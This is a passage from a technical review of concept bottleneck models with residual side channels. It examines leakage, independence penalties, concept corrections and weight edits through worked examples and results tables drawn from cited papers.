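The invented models below each classify 100 patients by adding g and r. In each model, positive and negative values are equally common, and r has the opposite sign to g for half of the patients who receive a nonzero r. This makes g and r uncorrelated.

| Model | Values of g | Values of r | g's share of variance | Decisions changed by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±4 for everyone | ±3 for everyone | 64% | 0% |
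| B | ±10 for 20 patients, ±0.5 for 80 | ±1 for everyone | 95% | 40% |
| C | ±4 for everyone | ±5 for 4 patients, 0 for 96 | 94% | 2% |

In model A, r is large but never large enough to reverse g's decision. In model B, the 20 patients with extreme scores account for nearly all of the variance in g. The other 80 have scores close to the threshold, and r reverses the decision for half of them. So model B has a much higher variance share, and r also changes far more of its decisions.

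A weight's sign can mislead even when both of these measures look good. Suppose that a and b are independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and that

g = 4a + 0.1b

r = 0.2(b² − 1)

The linear part supplies 99.5% of the variance, and r rarely changes a decision. But the slope of the full logit with respect to b is 0.1 + 0.4b, which is negative whenever b is below −0.25, so the positive weight on b has the wrong sign for about 40% of people.

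The two variance measures can also disagree with each other. If the full model leaves only random noise unexplained, then

π = 1 − Var(r) / Var(g + r)

This equals Var(g) / Var(g + r) when g and r are uncorrelated, but not otherwise. The earlier rule 2c + 3z, where c and z have a correlation of 0.5, has a total variance of 19. These are three ways to split it:

| g | r | π | Var(g) / Var(g + r) |
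|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5c | −1.5c + 3z | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2c | 3z | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 6c | −4c + 3z | 0.32 | 1.89 |

All three models make the same predictions. Sequential fitting produces the first split, which has the highest π. In the last row, the variance share exceeds 1 because r cancels much of g. The diagnostic from findr can therefore be safely read as a share only after orthogonalisation.

For a two-class model that adds g and r, the decision disagreement rate equals 1 − SIS if r averages zero. If r equals −1 for everyone, SIS is 1 because r carries no information about any individual, but deleting r would raise every logit by 1 and could change many decisions. A developer can avoid this difference by moving the average of r into the intercept of g before computing either measure.

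SIS also differs from Havasi and colleagues' completeness score, which measures how much task information the concepts contain. The MNIST-Addition results show that a model can have complete concepts and still rely on the side channel for its answer.

### Individual predictions

Even when g's average share is high, r can determine the prediction for some patients. In model C above, g accounts for 94% of the variance, and its classification matches the full model's for 98 patients out of 100. For one of the other two, g gives a logit of 4, or a 98% chance of malignancy, but r contributes −5, which lowers the full model's probability to 27%. A doctor who saw only the concept weights would find strong evidence of cancer and no reason for the benign prediction.

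An additive model makes it easy to find cases where the residual reverses a decision, because a developer can print the interpretable term g and the residual r separately for every patient. With a decision threshold of 0, the residual reverses the decision only if it has the opposite sign to g and a larger magnitude. Wang and colleagues show this breakdown for one Parkinson's patient, for whom the black-box term contributed only 0.011 to the predicted symptom score.

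SIS also misses cases where r dominates a prediction without reversing it. If g is 0.1 and r is 3, the concepts alone predict malignancy with only 52% confidence, and adding r raises it to 96%.

The penalties in PIE and in Debot and Marra's method add up over trees or inputs, so training can still produce a few very large residuals if they improve accuracy enough. A hard limit on r would cap the residual in every case. If the absolute value of r could never exceed 1, r could not reverse any two-class prediction that g made with more than 73% confidence. The limit would lower accuracy in cases where a missing concept should outweigh the ones on the list.

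## Does the residual repeat what the concepts already say?

The size of a residual does not show how much of it repeats the listed concepts. In a skin lesion model, the residual may supply a concept missing from the list, such as asymmetry, and it may also repeat part of the effect of a listed concept, such as a veil. This repetition is possible because part of the veil's effect can move from g to r without changing any prediction.

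### Two meanings of leakage

Researchers use the word "leakage" both for this repetition and for extra information hidden in the concept scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example of the second kind in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the remaining images on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the concept labels could not help separate odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The scores varied slightly with each digit's appearance, and the second network used that variation.

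Espinosa Zarlenga expresses this with mutual information. If C is a concept's label, Ĉ is its score and Y is the task label, the score leaks task information when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

A score can also leak information about another concept, if it is more informative about that concept than the label is.

A residual can repeat the concepts even if their scores carry no hidden information. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of the variation that the digit network used, but a residual can still compute the concepts from the embedding.

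### An unlabelled unit in the bottleneck

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether a spare unit would capture the missing information and keep it out of the labelled concepts. They generated three independent numbers and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but the models received labels for only two. Those two signs determine the answer only when they agree, so the best possible AUC from their true values is 0.875.

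A jointly trained bottleneck with two units reached 0.999 because its concept scores contained information about the third sign. Each score predicted that sign with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score with no information about it would have an AUC of 0.5. Adding an unlabelled third unit preserved the model's accuracy but lowered that AUC only to about 0.69.

The new unit predicted the missing sign with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, which Mahinpei and colleagues interpret as a failure to align with it consistently. But an unlabelled unit can take high values either when the sign is present or when it is absent, so an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, the AUC in a typical run was about 0.4 away from chance (0.5), and the unit often did encode the missing sign. By the same calculation, the typical distances from chance for the two labelled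 signs were 0.2 and 0.3, so the unit apparently repeated information about them as well.

### A side channel and a completeness score

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) keeps information missing from the concepts out of the concept scores by giving it a separate path. The label predictor receives the concepts only as 0-or-1 values, along with unlabelled 0-or-1 variables that another part of the network predicts from the input. The paper uses 20 of these variables for hospital records and 100 for bird photographs.

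They also defined a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The numerator is the information that the concepts c give about the label y. The denominator is the information from the concepts and the input x together. A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing. In practice, they estimate the ratio from prediction losses:

C ≈ [H(y) − loss without the side channel] / [H(y) − loss with it]

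H(y) is the entropy of the label, which equals the loss of the best prediction that ignores every input. If H(y) is 1 bit and the two losses are 0.6 and 0.2 bits, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

To calculate the loss without the side channel, a small extra network predicts the unlabelled variables from the concepts alone, so the score cannot detect repetition. Suppose the unlabelled variables merely copy the concepts, and the label predictor uses only the copies. The extra network can reproduce the copies perfectly, so the two losses are equal and C = 1. The same model would have a low Sidechannel Independence Score, because fixing the copies would change many of its predictions.

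When Havasi and colleagues trained models on shortened concept lists, adding a side channel matched the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck with soft scores. Averaging out the side channel lowered accuracy to that of a model without one. As they restored the concepts, completeness rose to 1. On the bird dataset, completeness reached 1 before the accuracy from true concepts peaked. A belly-colour label can help identify a species even when the photograph hides the belly, but then it adds nothing to completeness.

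Restricting concepts to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy only slightly. With all 112 bird concepts and no side channel, the model identified 81.7% of species, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model. It also predicted every concept correctly on 81.4% of images, compared with 47.9% for the soft model. Adding the side channel increased total training time by about 6% on the birds but made it 2.7 times as long on the hospital records.

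Koh and colleagues worried that a side channel might carry the label and make concept corrections useless. Havasi and colleagues found that supplying true concepts still improved predictions. This is encouraging but does not rule out repetition, because a predictor can benefit from a correct concept even when the side channel carries most of the same information.

### Uncorrelated but not independent

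The obvious way to prevent repetition is to make r uncorrelated with the concepts, as orthogonalisation does. But a residual can be uncorrelated with a concept and still depend on it completely. Let c be symmetric around zero with a variance of 1, and let

r = c² − 1

Suppose r = c² − 1, so that r is 3, 0, −1, 0 or 3 when c is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If each positive value of c is as likely as its negative counterpart, E[c³] and E[c] are both zero, so the covariance of c and r, which is E[c³] − E[c], is also zero. Linear orthogonalisation therefore leaves r unchanged, even though c determines r exactly and r determines the absolute value of c.

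Mahinpei and colleagues found the same weakness in concept whitening, a method that decorrelates a network's concept dimensions during training. They aligned two dimensions with the digits 1 and 2 and left the digit 3 unlabelled. The result passed the method's purity checks, but they could predict all three digits from any of the dimensions.

Independence is a stronger condition that requires zero mutual information between r and the concepts. It prevents repetition but also rules out some useful residuals. For example, r could no longer add a curve or an interaction that g is too simple to express. It also could not be the missing concept itself if that concept is correlated with one on the list. In the earlier rule 2c + 3z, with c and z jointly normal, independence gives c a weight of 3.5, as orthogonalisation does, rather than 2, its effect when z is held fixed.

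### Training the residual to be independent

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways of separating a residual layer from the concepts. One whitens the two layers together, which removes their correlations. Another adds a penalty on the squared covariances between concepts and residual units. (The published formula skips pairs with the same index. If the code does too, residual unit 1 could copy concept 1 without a penalty.)

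The third method penalises an estimate of mutual information. An auxiliary network q learns to predict the residual from the concepts, and the penalty is

average log q(r|c) for matched pairs − average log q(r|c) for shuffled pairs

A matched pair comes from one image, while a shuffled pair combines the concepts of one image with the residual of another. If the residual is independent of the concepts, q does equally well on both kinds of pair and the penalty is zero. For r = c² − 1, a sufficiently flexible q would do much better on the matched pairs, so this method can detect a dependence that the covariance penalty misses.

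To test the results, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced each image's predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of a random image. They also replaced each image's residual with that of a random image. The table shows accuracy after each replacement. On CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each.

| Task | Separation method | Normal | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
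|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | covariance penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | mutual information | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Birds | none | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Birds | covariance penalty | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Birds | whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
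| Birds | mutual information | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Knee x-rays | none | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee x-rays | covariance penalty | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Knee x-rays | whitening | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Knee x-rays | mutual information | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Without separation, giving the CIFAR-100 model a random group barely changed its accuracy, so the residual must have carried the group as well as the class within it. Removing correlation did not help. With the mutual information penalty, accuracy fell to 0.08. A random group is right one time in 20, so even a model that relied fully on the group would score about 0.83 / 20, or 0.04.

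The first row also shows why the test with true concepts is not enough. Supplying the true group raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72, even though the residual repeated nearly everything in the group.

An additive model can still identify the class when r is independent of the group. For example, r could encode only a class's number within its group, from 1 to 5. If g adds 10 points to every class in the right group and r adds 10 to every class with the right number, only the correct class gets 20. But the number has no meaning by itself, since the same value of r could indicate a dolphin in one group and an oak in another.

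The mutual information penalty did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it lowered accuracy by three points on the bird task and five on the x-ray task, where the hybrid scored lower than a plain bottleneck (0.67 against 0.69). It also lowered accuracy by three points in a version of the bird task with noisier concept labels. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the penalty forced the model in that version to rely on concepts that were not worth using.

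A model can depend on its concepts and still depend on its residual. Debot and Marra argue that methods for maximising concept use therefore set a weaker standard than limiting reliance on the side channel. For example, the best-separated CIFAR-100 model still relied on its residual, as its accuracy fell to 0.11 with a random residual.

### Turning residual directions into named concepts

A developer can also try to find out what the residual contains and add that to the list of concepts, instead of restricting the residual. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing learned directions with CLIP's embeddings of words.

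Their residual first projects the embedding onto D learned vectors and then applies a linear classifier:

r(h) = BUh

The rows of U are the vectors, and B holds the classifier's weights. This is the linear residual of PCBM-h restricted to D directions, so there are only D vectors to name. Each training batch has one update that trains g without the residual and another that trains B and U with g fixed, so g never adjusts to r, as in sequential fitting.

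The method then replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time:

1. Remove one residual vector and add a new vector to the concept list, starting near the average of the existing concepts.
2. Train the new vector to help g predict the label, with a penalty that pulls it toward the M most similar words in a bank of nouns and adjectives.
3. Retrain the remaining residual vectors, then repeat until none are left.

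If this works, the final model has a longer concept list and no black-box part. Shang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of black-box models on several datasets. But a bottleneck built from random directions can also come close to black-box accuracy, so high accuracy does not confirm that the concepts are named correctly.

The procedure can give a vector the wrong name. The new vector does not start from the one it replaces, so it may learn something different. It can also end up between several words without matching any of them. The word bank includes the original concepts, and the loss does not prevent a new vector from duplicating one. Checking the names would require labelled images to test whether a direction called "striped" responds to stripes.

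### The case against leakage

Critics argue that leakage makes explanations unreliable. Havasi and colleagues point out that a user cannot tell whether a concept score is high because the concept is present or because the score encodes something else. One of their jointly trained bird models identified species with 82.1% accuracy but predicted every concept correctly on only 0.1% of images. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies leakage as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on patterns that predict the label in its training data but may fail elsewhere.

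Not all critics count side channels as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. It exempts models with side channels because they can legitimately exceed that limit. On CIFAR-100, knowing an image's true group allows at most 20% accuracy, so a hybrid with 60% accuracy would have 40 points of leakage without the exemption. The measure would also miss repetition of the concepts by the residual, since the hybrids with and without a mutual information penalty both scored 60%.

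### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses a broader definition that includes side channels, and argues that leakage is often necessary because real concept lists are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual R to supply everything about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

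Localisation requires each concept's own information to stay in its score:

I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, other scores) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other concepts)

Here Ĉᵢ is the part of the representation that changes when a user corrects concept i. If R contains a copy of the concept, the left side is zero, because the score adds nothing once R is known. Localisation therefore rules out such a copy. PCBM-h fails localisation if R is the whole embedding, because the embedding determines every concept score.

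Espinosa Zarlenga encourages sufficiency with an extra loss, the model's prediction error when it receives the true value of every concept. For a given R, the lowest possible cross-entropy from the true concepts and R is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so reducing this loss means increasing the information R supplies that the concepts lack. This follows if the predictor is sufficiently flexible and the residual stays the same when a user corrects the concepts.

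In the main experiment, a bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck. Its concept predictions were almost as good, with a mean AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the strict bottleneck. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0.

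The overlap shows that the largest weights still belonged to concepts, but not that concepts contributed most of the prediction. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 1 and appear in half the images, while 500 unlabelled units each have a weight of 0.1 and a variance of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the concepts contribute 1.25 to the variance of the prediction and the unlabelled units contribute 5. The residual then accounts for 80% of the variance, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

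The extra loss does not directly enforce localisation, and the argument for expecting it also has a gap. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that a network given the true concepts does not need to encode them again. But Zabounidis and colleagues also trained their predictors on true concepts, and without a separation penalty their residuals repeated the concepts almost completely.

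Espinosa Zarlenga's strongest reply to the critics is that when the concept list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck is much less accurate and explains the label no better, so a partial explanation of a good prediction may be worth more. Critics can answer that a strict bottleneck's concepts fully explain its predictions, including the wrong ones. Havasi and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, using the side channel when accuracy matters most and averaging it out when a user needs a complete explanation.

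### When benign leakage does harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as desired, and still get much worse when a user corrects a concept.

The counterexample has one listed concept C and one missing concept U, both independent coin flips. For illustration, let the outcome be C + 10U and let the concept detector be wrong 1% of the time. The residual is 1 if the predicted concept differs from U, and 0 if they match. The predictor can therefore recover U by comparing the residual with the predicted concept.

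Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, but the detector outputs 0 for C. The residual is 0, so the model predicts 0 when the true outcome is 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1. The residual stays at 0 and no longer matches the concept, so the predictor treats U as 1 and outputs 11, which increases the error from 1 to 10.

In this example, the residual is independent of the predicted concept, so even a perfect mutual information penalty would not prevent the failure. The failure occurs because the residual's effect on the prediction depends on the concept. An additive model has no such interaction, but correcting a concept can still make its prediction worse if r has already compensated for the detector's mistake. Verghese and colleagues used linear predictors, which are additive, in their simulations. Without special training, 84% of the possible orders for correcting five concepts were harmful.

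They then trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average prediction. But in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a penalty for any correction that raises the loss reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%.

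These percentages count any increase, however small. Before the further penalty, the largest increase in average loss was 0.0054 for a typical model. If the loss is cross-entropy, that is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value, though the drop may have been much larger for individual birds. The concepts were also corrected in random order, whereas an expert would probably start with those that looked wrong or mattered most.

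## Can users still correct concepts and edit the model?

Users can change a concept model's predictions in two ways through its readable part. They can correct a concept for one input, for example by marking "veil" as absent for one photograph in a skin lesion model. This correction is called a concept intervention, and it does not affect other photographs. Users can also edit a concept's weight, which affects every input. For example, a developer might delete the weight on "dog" from a model that recognises tables, because a dog is not part of a table.

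A residual that depends only on the embedding ignores both kinds of change. For a single concept with weight w, the hybrid's prediction is

wc + r(h)

Correcting the concept replaces c with c′, and deleting the weight replaces w with 0. Neither changes h, so r(h) stays the same. The prediction changes by w(c′ − c) after a correction and by −wc after a deletion, as it would without a residual. Kalampalikis and colleagues use the same rule in their side-channel model, where a correction updates only the path from the concepts to the label.

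### What remains in the residual

In the earlier worked example, the true rule is 2c + 3z and the fitted hybrid is

3.5c + (−1.5c + 3z)

Deleting the displayed weight of 3.5 leaves −1.5c + 3z. With z fixed, raising c by one unit raised the prediction by 2 before the edit and lowers it by 1.5 after. The user wanted the model to ignore the concept, but the edit reversed the concept's effect. To remove that effect at fixed z, the user would have to set the weight to 1.5, a number that can't be worked out from the list of concept weights.

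This fault can be hard to see in the training data. Inputs with a higher c also tend to have a higher z there, so the −1.5c and 3z terms offset each other on average and the edited predictions are uncorrelated with c. But people usually delete a weight because they expect the concept's correlations with other features to change after deployment. If c and z become uncorrelated, the terms no longer offset each other and the edited predictions fall as c rises.

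Retraining r on the original data would not help either, because without a penalty, r would learn 2c + 3z and restore the effect the user removed.

The same leftover term also affects corrections. Suppose the network misses a veil, so the embedding and the concept score both imply c = 0 when the true value is 1, and z is 0. The outcome is 2, but the hybrid predicts 0. When a user corrects c to 1, g rises to 3.5 but r stays at 0, so the prediction overshoots to 3.5. If r had also used the corrected value, it would have contributed −1.5, giving the correct prediction of 2.

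The next table repeats both calculations for other correlations between c and z, assuming detection errors are too rare to affect the fitted weights.

| Correlation of c and z | Displayed weight | Response to c after deleting the weight | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | −2.7 | 2 | 2.7 |

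In every row, r contains the term (2 − w)c. Deleting the concept leaves this term in place, and correcting the concept's value does not update it. Both operations work perfectly when c and z are uncorrelated, but when their correlation is 0.9, giving the model the true concept value makes its prediction worse.

### Deleting a known misleading concept

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested weight edits on MetaShift, an image dataset for studying the effects of changes in an object's surroundings. In each of ten scenarios, they trained a model to distinguish five classes, one of which always appeared with the same unrelated object in the training images. For example, every table in the training images had a dog nearby, while the tables in the test images had cats.

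They knew which concept was misleading and deleted its weight for the affected class. In a second version, they also enlarged the class's remaining positive weights to keep the total the same. If the weights were 3, 2 and 1, deleting the 3 would change the others to 4 and 2. Without this rescaling, the class tends to score lower than the other four because it has less total weight. As a benchmark, they also fine-tuned each model on images from the new setting. The edits didn't need those images.

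| Change to the model | Gain in accuracy, g alone | Gain in accuracy, g + r |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weight | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Delete the weight and rescale | 0.093 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tune on the new setting | 0.202 | 0.190 |

Both models started with an accuracy of about 0.66. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the hybrid's smaller gain to information about the misleading concept that remains in r. The pruning calculation shows how this can happen, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it did. With rescaling, g alone gained more than the hybrid in six scenarios, less in three and the same in one. The difference averaged 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.019. The scores are consistent with only 36 to 50 test images per scenario, so one image could change the accuracy by two or three percentage points.

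For deletion without rescaling, even the small difference in the table is doubtful. The detailed results for g alone average to a gain of 0.019 rather than 0.029, and 0.019 is almost the same as the hybrid's 0.017.

A difference in gains is also an indirect measure of what r contains. If both versions use the same g, an edit changes each image's logits by the same amount in both, so the gains can differ only because r changes how close each image is to switching class. A residual with no information about dogs could therefore still raise or lower the gain.

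### Asking users what to delete

Developers often don't know which concept is misleading, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models in nine MetaShift scenarios. Each volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They did not know what the misleading companion was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished every scenario.

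The volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took about 34 seconds. All 30 improved the model's average accuracy, and eight improved it in every scenario. The table compares their deletions with random deletions of the same number of concepts, and with a greedy search that used test accuracy to choose from the same ten concepts. The scores are for the affected class.

| Model | Unedited | Random deletion | Users' deletion | Greedy search | Fine-tuning |
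|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| g + r | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

Deleting concepts let users raise accuracy by 0.099 with g alone and by 0.094 with the hybrid. Random deletion lowered accuracy in both, so the improvement came from the users' choices and not from having fewer concepts. The results varied greatly between scenarios. Users raised the hybrid's accuracy on keyboards from 0.520 to 0.788 when cats had accompanied every keyboard in training, but they did not change its accuracy when lamps had accompanied every painting.

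It is tempting to compare these nearly equal gains with the unequal ones from the controlled test and conclude that human judgement overcame the residual. But the two experiments differed in several other ways:

| | Controlled test | User study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the embedding | ResNet trained on ImageNet | CLIP-ResNet50 |
| Concepts | labelled visual concepts | text phrases from ConceptNet |
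| Who chose the deletions | researchers who knew the misleading concept | users who did not |
| Concepts deleted per scenario | 1 | 3.65 on average |
| Edit with the main reported gain | deletion with rescaling | deletion |

Most of the scenarios also differed. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the contrast. The user study shows that edits can be useful even when a model has a residual. However, accuracy can rise while the residual r still responds to a cat, so the study does not show that the edited hybrids stopped using the deleted concepts.

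*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* did not reproduce the benefits of editing, so they are uncertain even before adding r.

### Correcting one image at a time

The 2022 experiments tested edits to weights but not corrections to individual images. Laguna and colleagues filled this gap in 2024. They replaced randomly chosen concept predictions with the true values and plotted performance against the number of corrections. They also defined a model's intervenability as

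average loss before corrections − average loss after corrections

A larger value means that corrections help more.

They tested the hybrid on synthetic data with incomplete concepts, animal photographs and two collections of chest x-rays. Adding a linear residual slightly improved average performance but had no significant effect on the steepness of the curves. The algebra predicts this for a fixed r, since each correction changes the logits by the same amount with or without the residual. The harmful corrections described earlier occurred on the synthetic data. On the x-rays, where the concepts were findings such as fractures and fluid in the lungs, corrections helped slightly, did nothing or did harm.

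Laguna and colleagues' main proposal is to edit the embedding instead of the concept score. They first train a probe q, a small model that predicts the concepts from the embedding. After a user supplies corrected concepts c′, the method looks for a new embedding h′ that minimises

λ × [concept loss of q(h′) against c′] + distance between h and h′

Laguna and colleagues correct concepts in ordinary networks by finding an embedding h′, close to the original, from which a probe predicts the corrected concepts. The rest of the network then makes its prediction from h′. Using h′ in PCBM-h would update r as well as g.

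The updated prediction would still depend on how the embedding represents its information. Suppose the embedding's two features are c and z. The smallest change that raises c by one unit leaves z unchanged, so the hybrid's prediction rises by 2, as it should. If the features are instead c and z − 0.5c, the smallest change keeps z − 0.5c fixed, which raises z by half a unit and the prediction by 3.5.

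The results also depended on how "close" was defined. On the animal photographs, corrections helped an ordinary network when the method used straight-line distance, but slightly lowered the network's AUC when the method used the angle between embeddings. On the x-rays, corrections did not help ordinary networks until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers to predict well from corrected embeddings. After that, corrections helped these networks more than they helped standard concept bottlenecks.

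### A residual that responds to corrections

Marcou and colleagues (October 2026) update the residual directly in their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model (Res-SCBM). For each image, the network predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over concept logits and residual logits, with a mean for every logit and a covariance matrix that describes how their uncertainties are related. The model converts the logits to probabilities, samples a 0 or 1 for each variable, and passes all the samples to one linear classifier.

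A user's correction is a yes or no, so the model first converts it to a logit. "Yes" becomes the 95th percentile of the probabilities that the model predicted for that concept in training, and "no" becomes the 5th percentile. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian then updates the residual:

new residual mean = μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (c′ − μ꜀)

Here μᵣ and μ꜀ are the original means of the residual and concept logits, Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance matrix of the concept logits, Σᵣ꜀ contains the covariances between residual and concept logits, and c′ is the vector of corrected logits. Σᵣ꜀Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a linear regression of the residual logits on the concept logits.

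For example, suppose "stripes" has a mean logit of −1 and a variance of 1.5, while a residual variable has a mean of 0.5 and a covariance of 0.6 with "stripes". A user says that the animal has stripes, which the model converts to a logit of 2. The residual's mean becomes

0.5 + (0.6 / 1.5) × [2 − (−1)] = 1.7

If the covariance were zero, the residual would not change. Marcou and colleagues therefore want some dependence between the residual and the concepts, but not so much that the residual merely repeats them. This differs from the methods that train the residual to be independent of the concepts.

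The covariance describes uncertainty within one image, not patterns across images. A residual variable may be high for every striped animal, but if the network predicts the residual and "stripes" from each image with little shared uncertainty, their covariance can still be close to zero. Correcting "stripes" would then leave the residual almost unchanged. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

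### Training for useful corrections

A responsive residual could still dominate the prediction, so Marcou and colleagues add a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, which measures the prediction error when every concept is corrected. Their version updates the residual with the conditioning formula before measuring the error. The total loss adds this error to the usual concept and label losses and a penalty that favours a simpler pattern of dependence between variables.

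The original loss leaves the residual fixed after a correction, but it can still change how corrections affect predictions. When Verghese and colleagues trained bird models without it, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198, whereas the same corrections lowered the prediction loss by 0.0019 in models trained with it.

Marcou and colleagues tested Res-SCBM on complete and shortened concept lists for birds and animals. The shortened lists kept 22 of 112 bird concepts and 9 of 85 animal concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent before any corrections, averaged over three training runs. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score, so it can also hold information missing from the list.

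| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Bottleneck with 0-or-1 concepts | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic bottleneck, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM without the correction loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
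| Res-SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The residual made little difference with complete lists, but with shortened lists it raised accuracy over the stochastic bottleneck by about 19 points for birds and 23 for animals.

Res-SCBM also responded to corrections. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%. A linear classifier that received only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual still added useful information. The concept embedding model was slightly more accurate when all the concepts were corrected, but Res-SCBM was more accurate when only a few were, which is closer to how people would use the model.

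These gains probably overstate what a user could achieve with a single photograph. All images of a species share the same concept labels, even for features that a photograph hides, so supplying the "true" concepts partly tells the model which species it is.

On both animal tasks, however, the first few corrections slightly lowered the model's accuracy in predicting concepts before further corrections raised it. On the complete animal list, Res-SCBM remained below the linear classifier's 100% accuracy after every correction.

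With 20 residual variables and 22 bird concepts, the model responded to corrections even without the correction loss, though less strongly than with it. With 500 residual variables and no correction loss, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy, regardless of how many were corrected. Adding the loss made the large model respond almost as strongly as the small one. All four versions predicted the concepts about equally well, so the difference came from how the models used them.

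All four versions used the conditioning formula, so the formula alone was not enough to keep the large model responsive. Marcou and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the correction loss but leaves the residual fixed, so it is hard to say how much the joint Gaussian adds. A drawback of the joint Gaussian is that its covariance matrix grows quickly with the number of residual variables. With 22 concepts, the matrix has 903 distinct entries per image for 20 residual variables and 136,503 for 500.

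### Fewer harmful corrections or weaker ones?

A model trained on fully corrected concepts can still get worse after partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues reduced this harm with a penalty on harmful steps. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the penalty also made corrections more useful.

They divide the effect of corrections into harm, the average increase in loss, and useful gain, the average decrease:

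loss after corrections = loss before + harm − useful gain

A model can cause less harm simply by responding less to users' corrections, and one that ignored them completely would cause none. Suppose one correction raises the loss by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.5. Averaged over both corrections, the harm is 0.1 and the gain is 0.25, so the net benefit is 0.15. If a model responds half as strongly and both changes halve, the harm falls to 0.05, but the net benefit also falls to 0.075.

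Lai and colleagues reproduced the bird experiment with 80 new sets of 50 concepts. In every set, the penalty reduced harm but raised the average loss before, during and after corrections. After they recalibrated the models' confidence, the increase was small but consistent, at about 0.005. They then took the models trained without the penalty and shrank their responses to corrections, typically to 13% of the original size. This produced the same maximum harm as the penalty, with a lower loss throughout.

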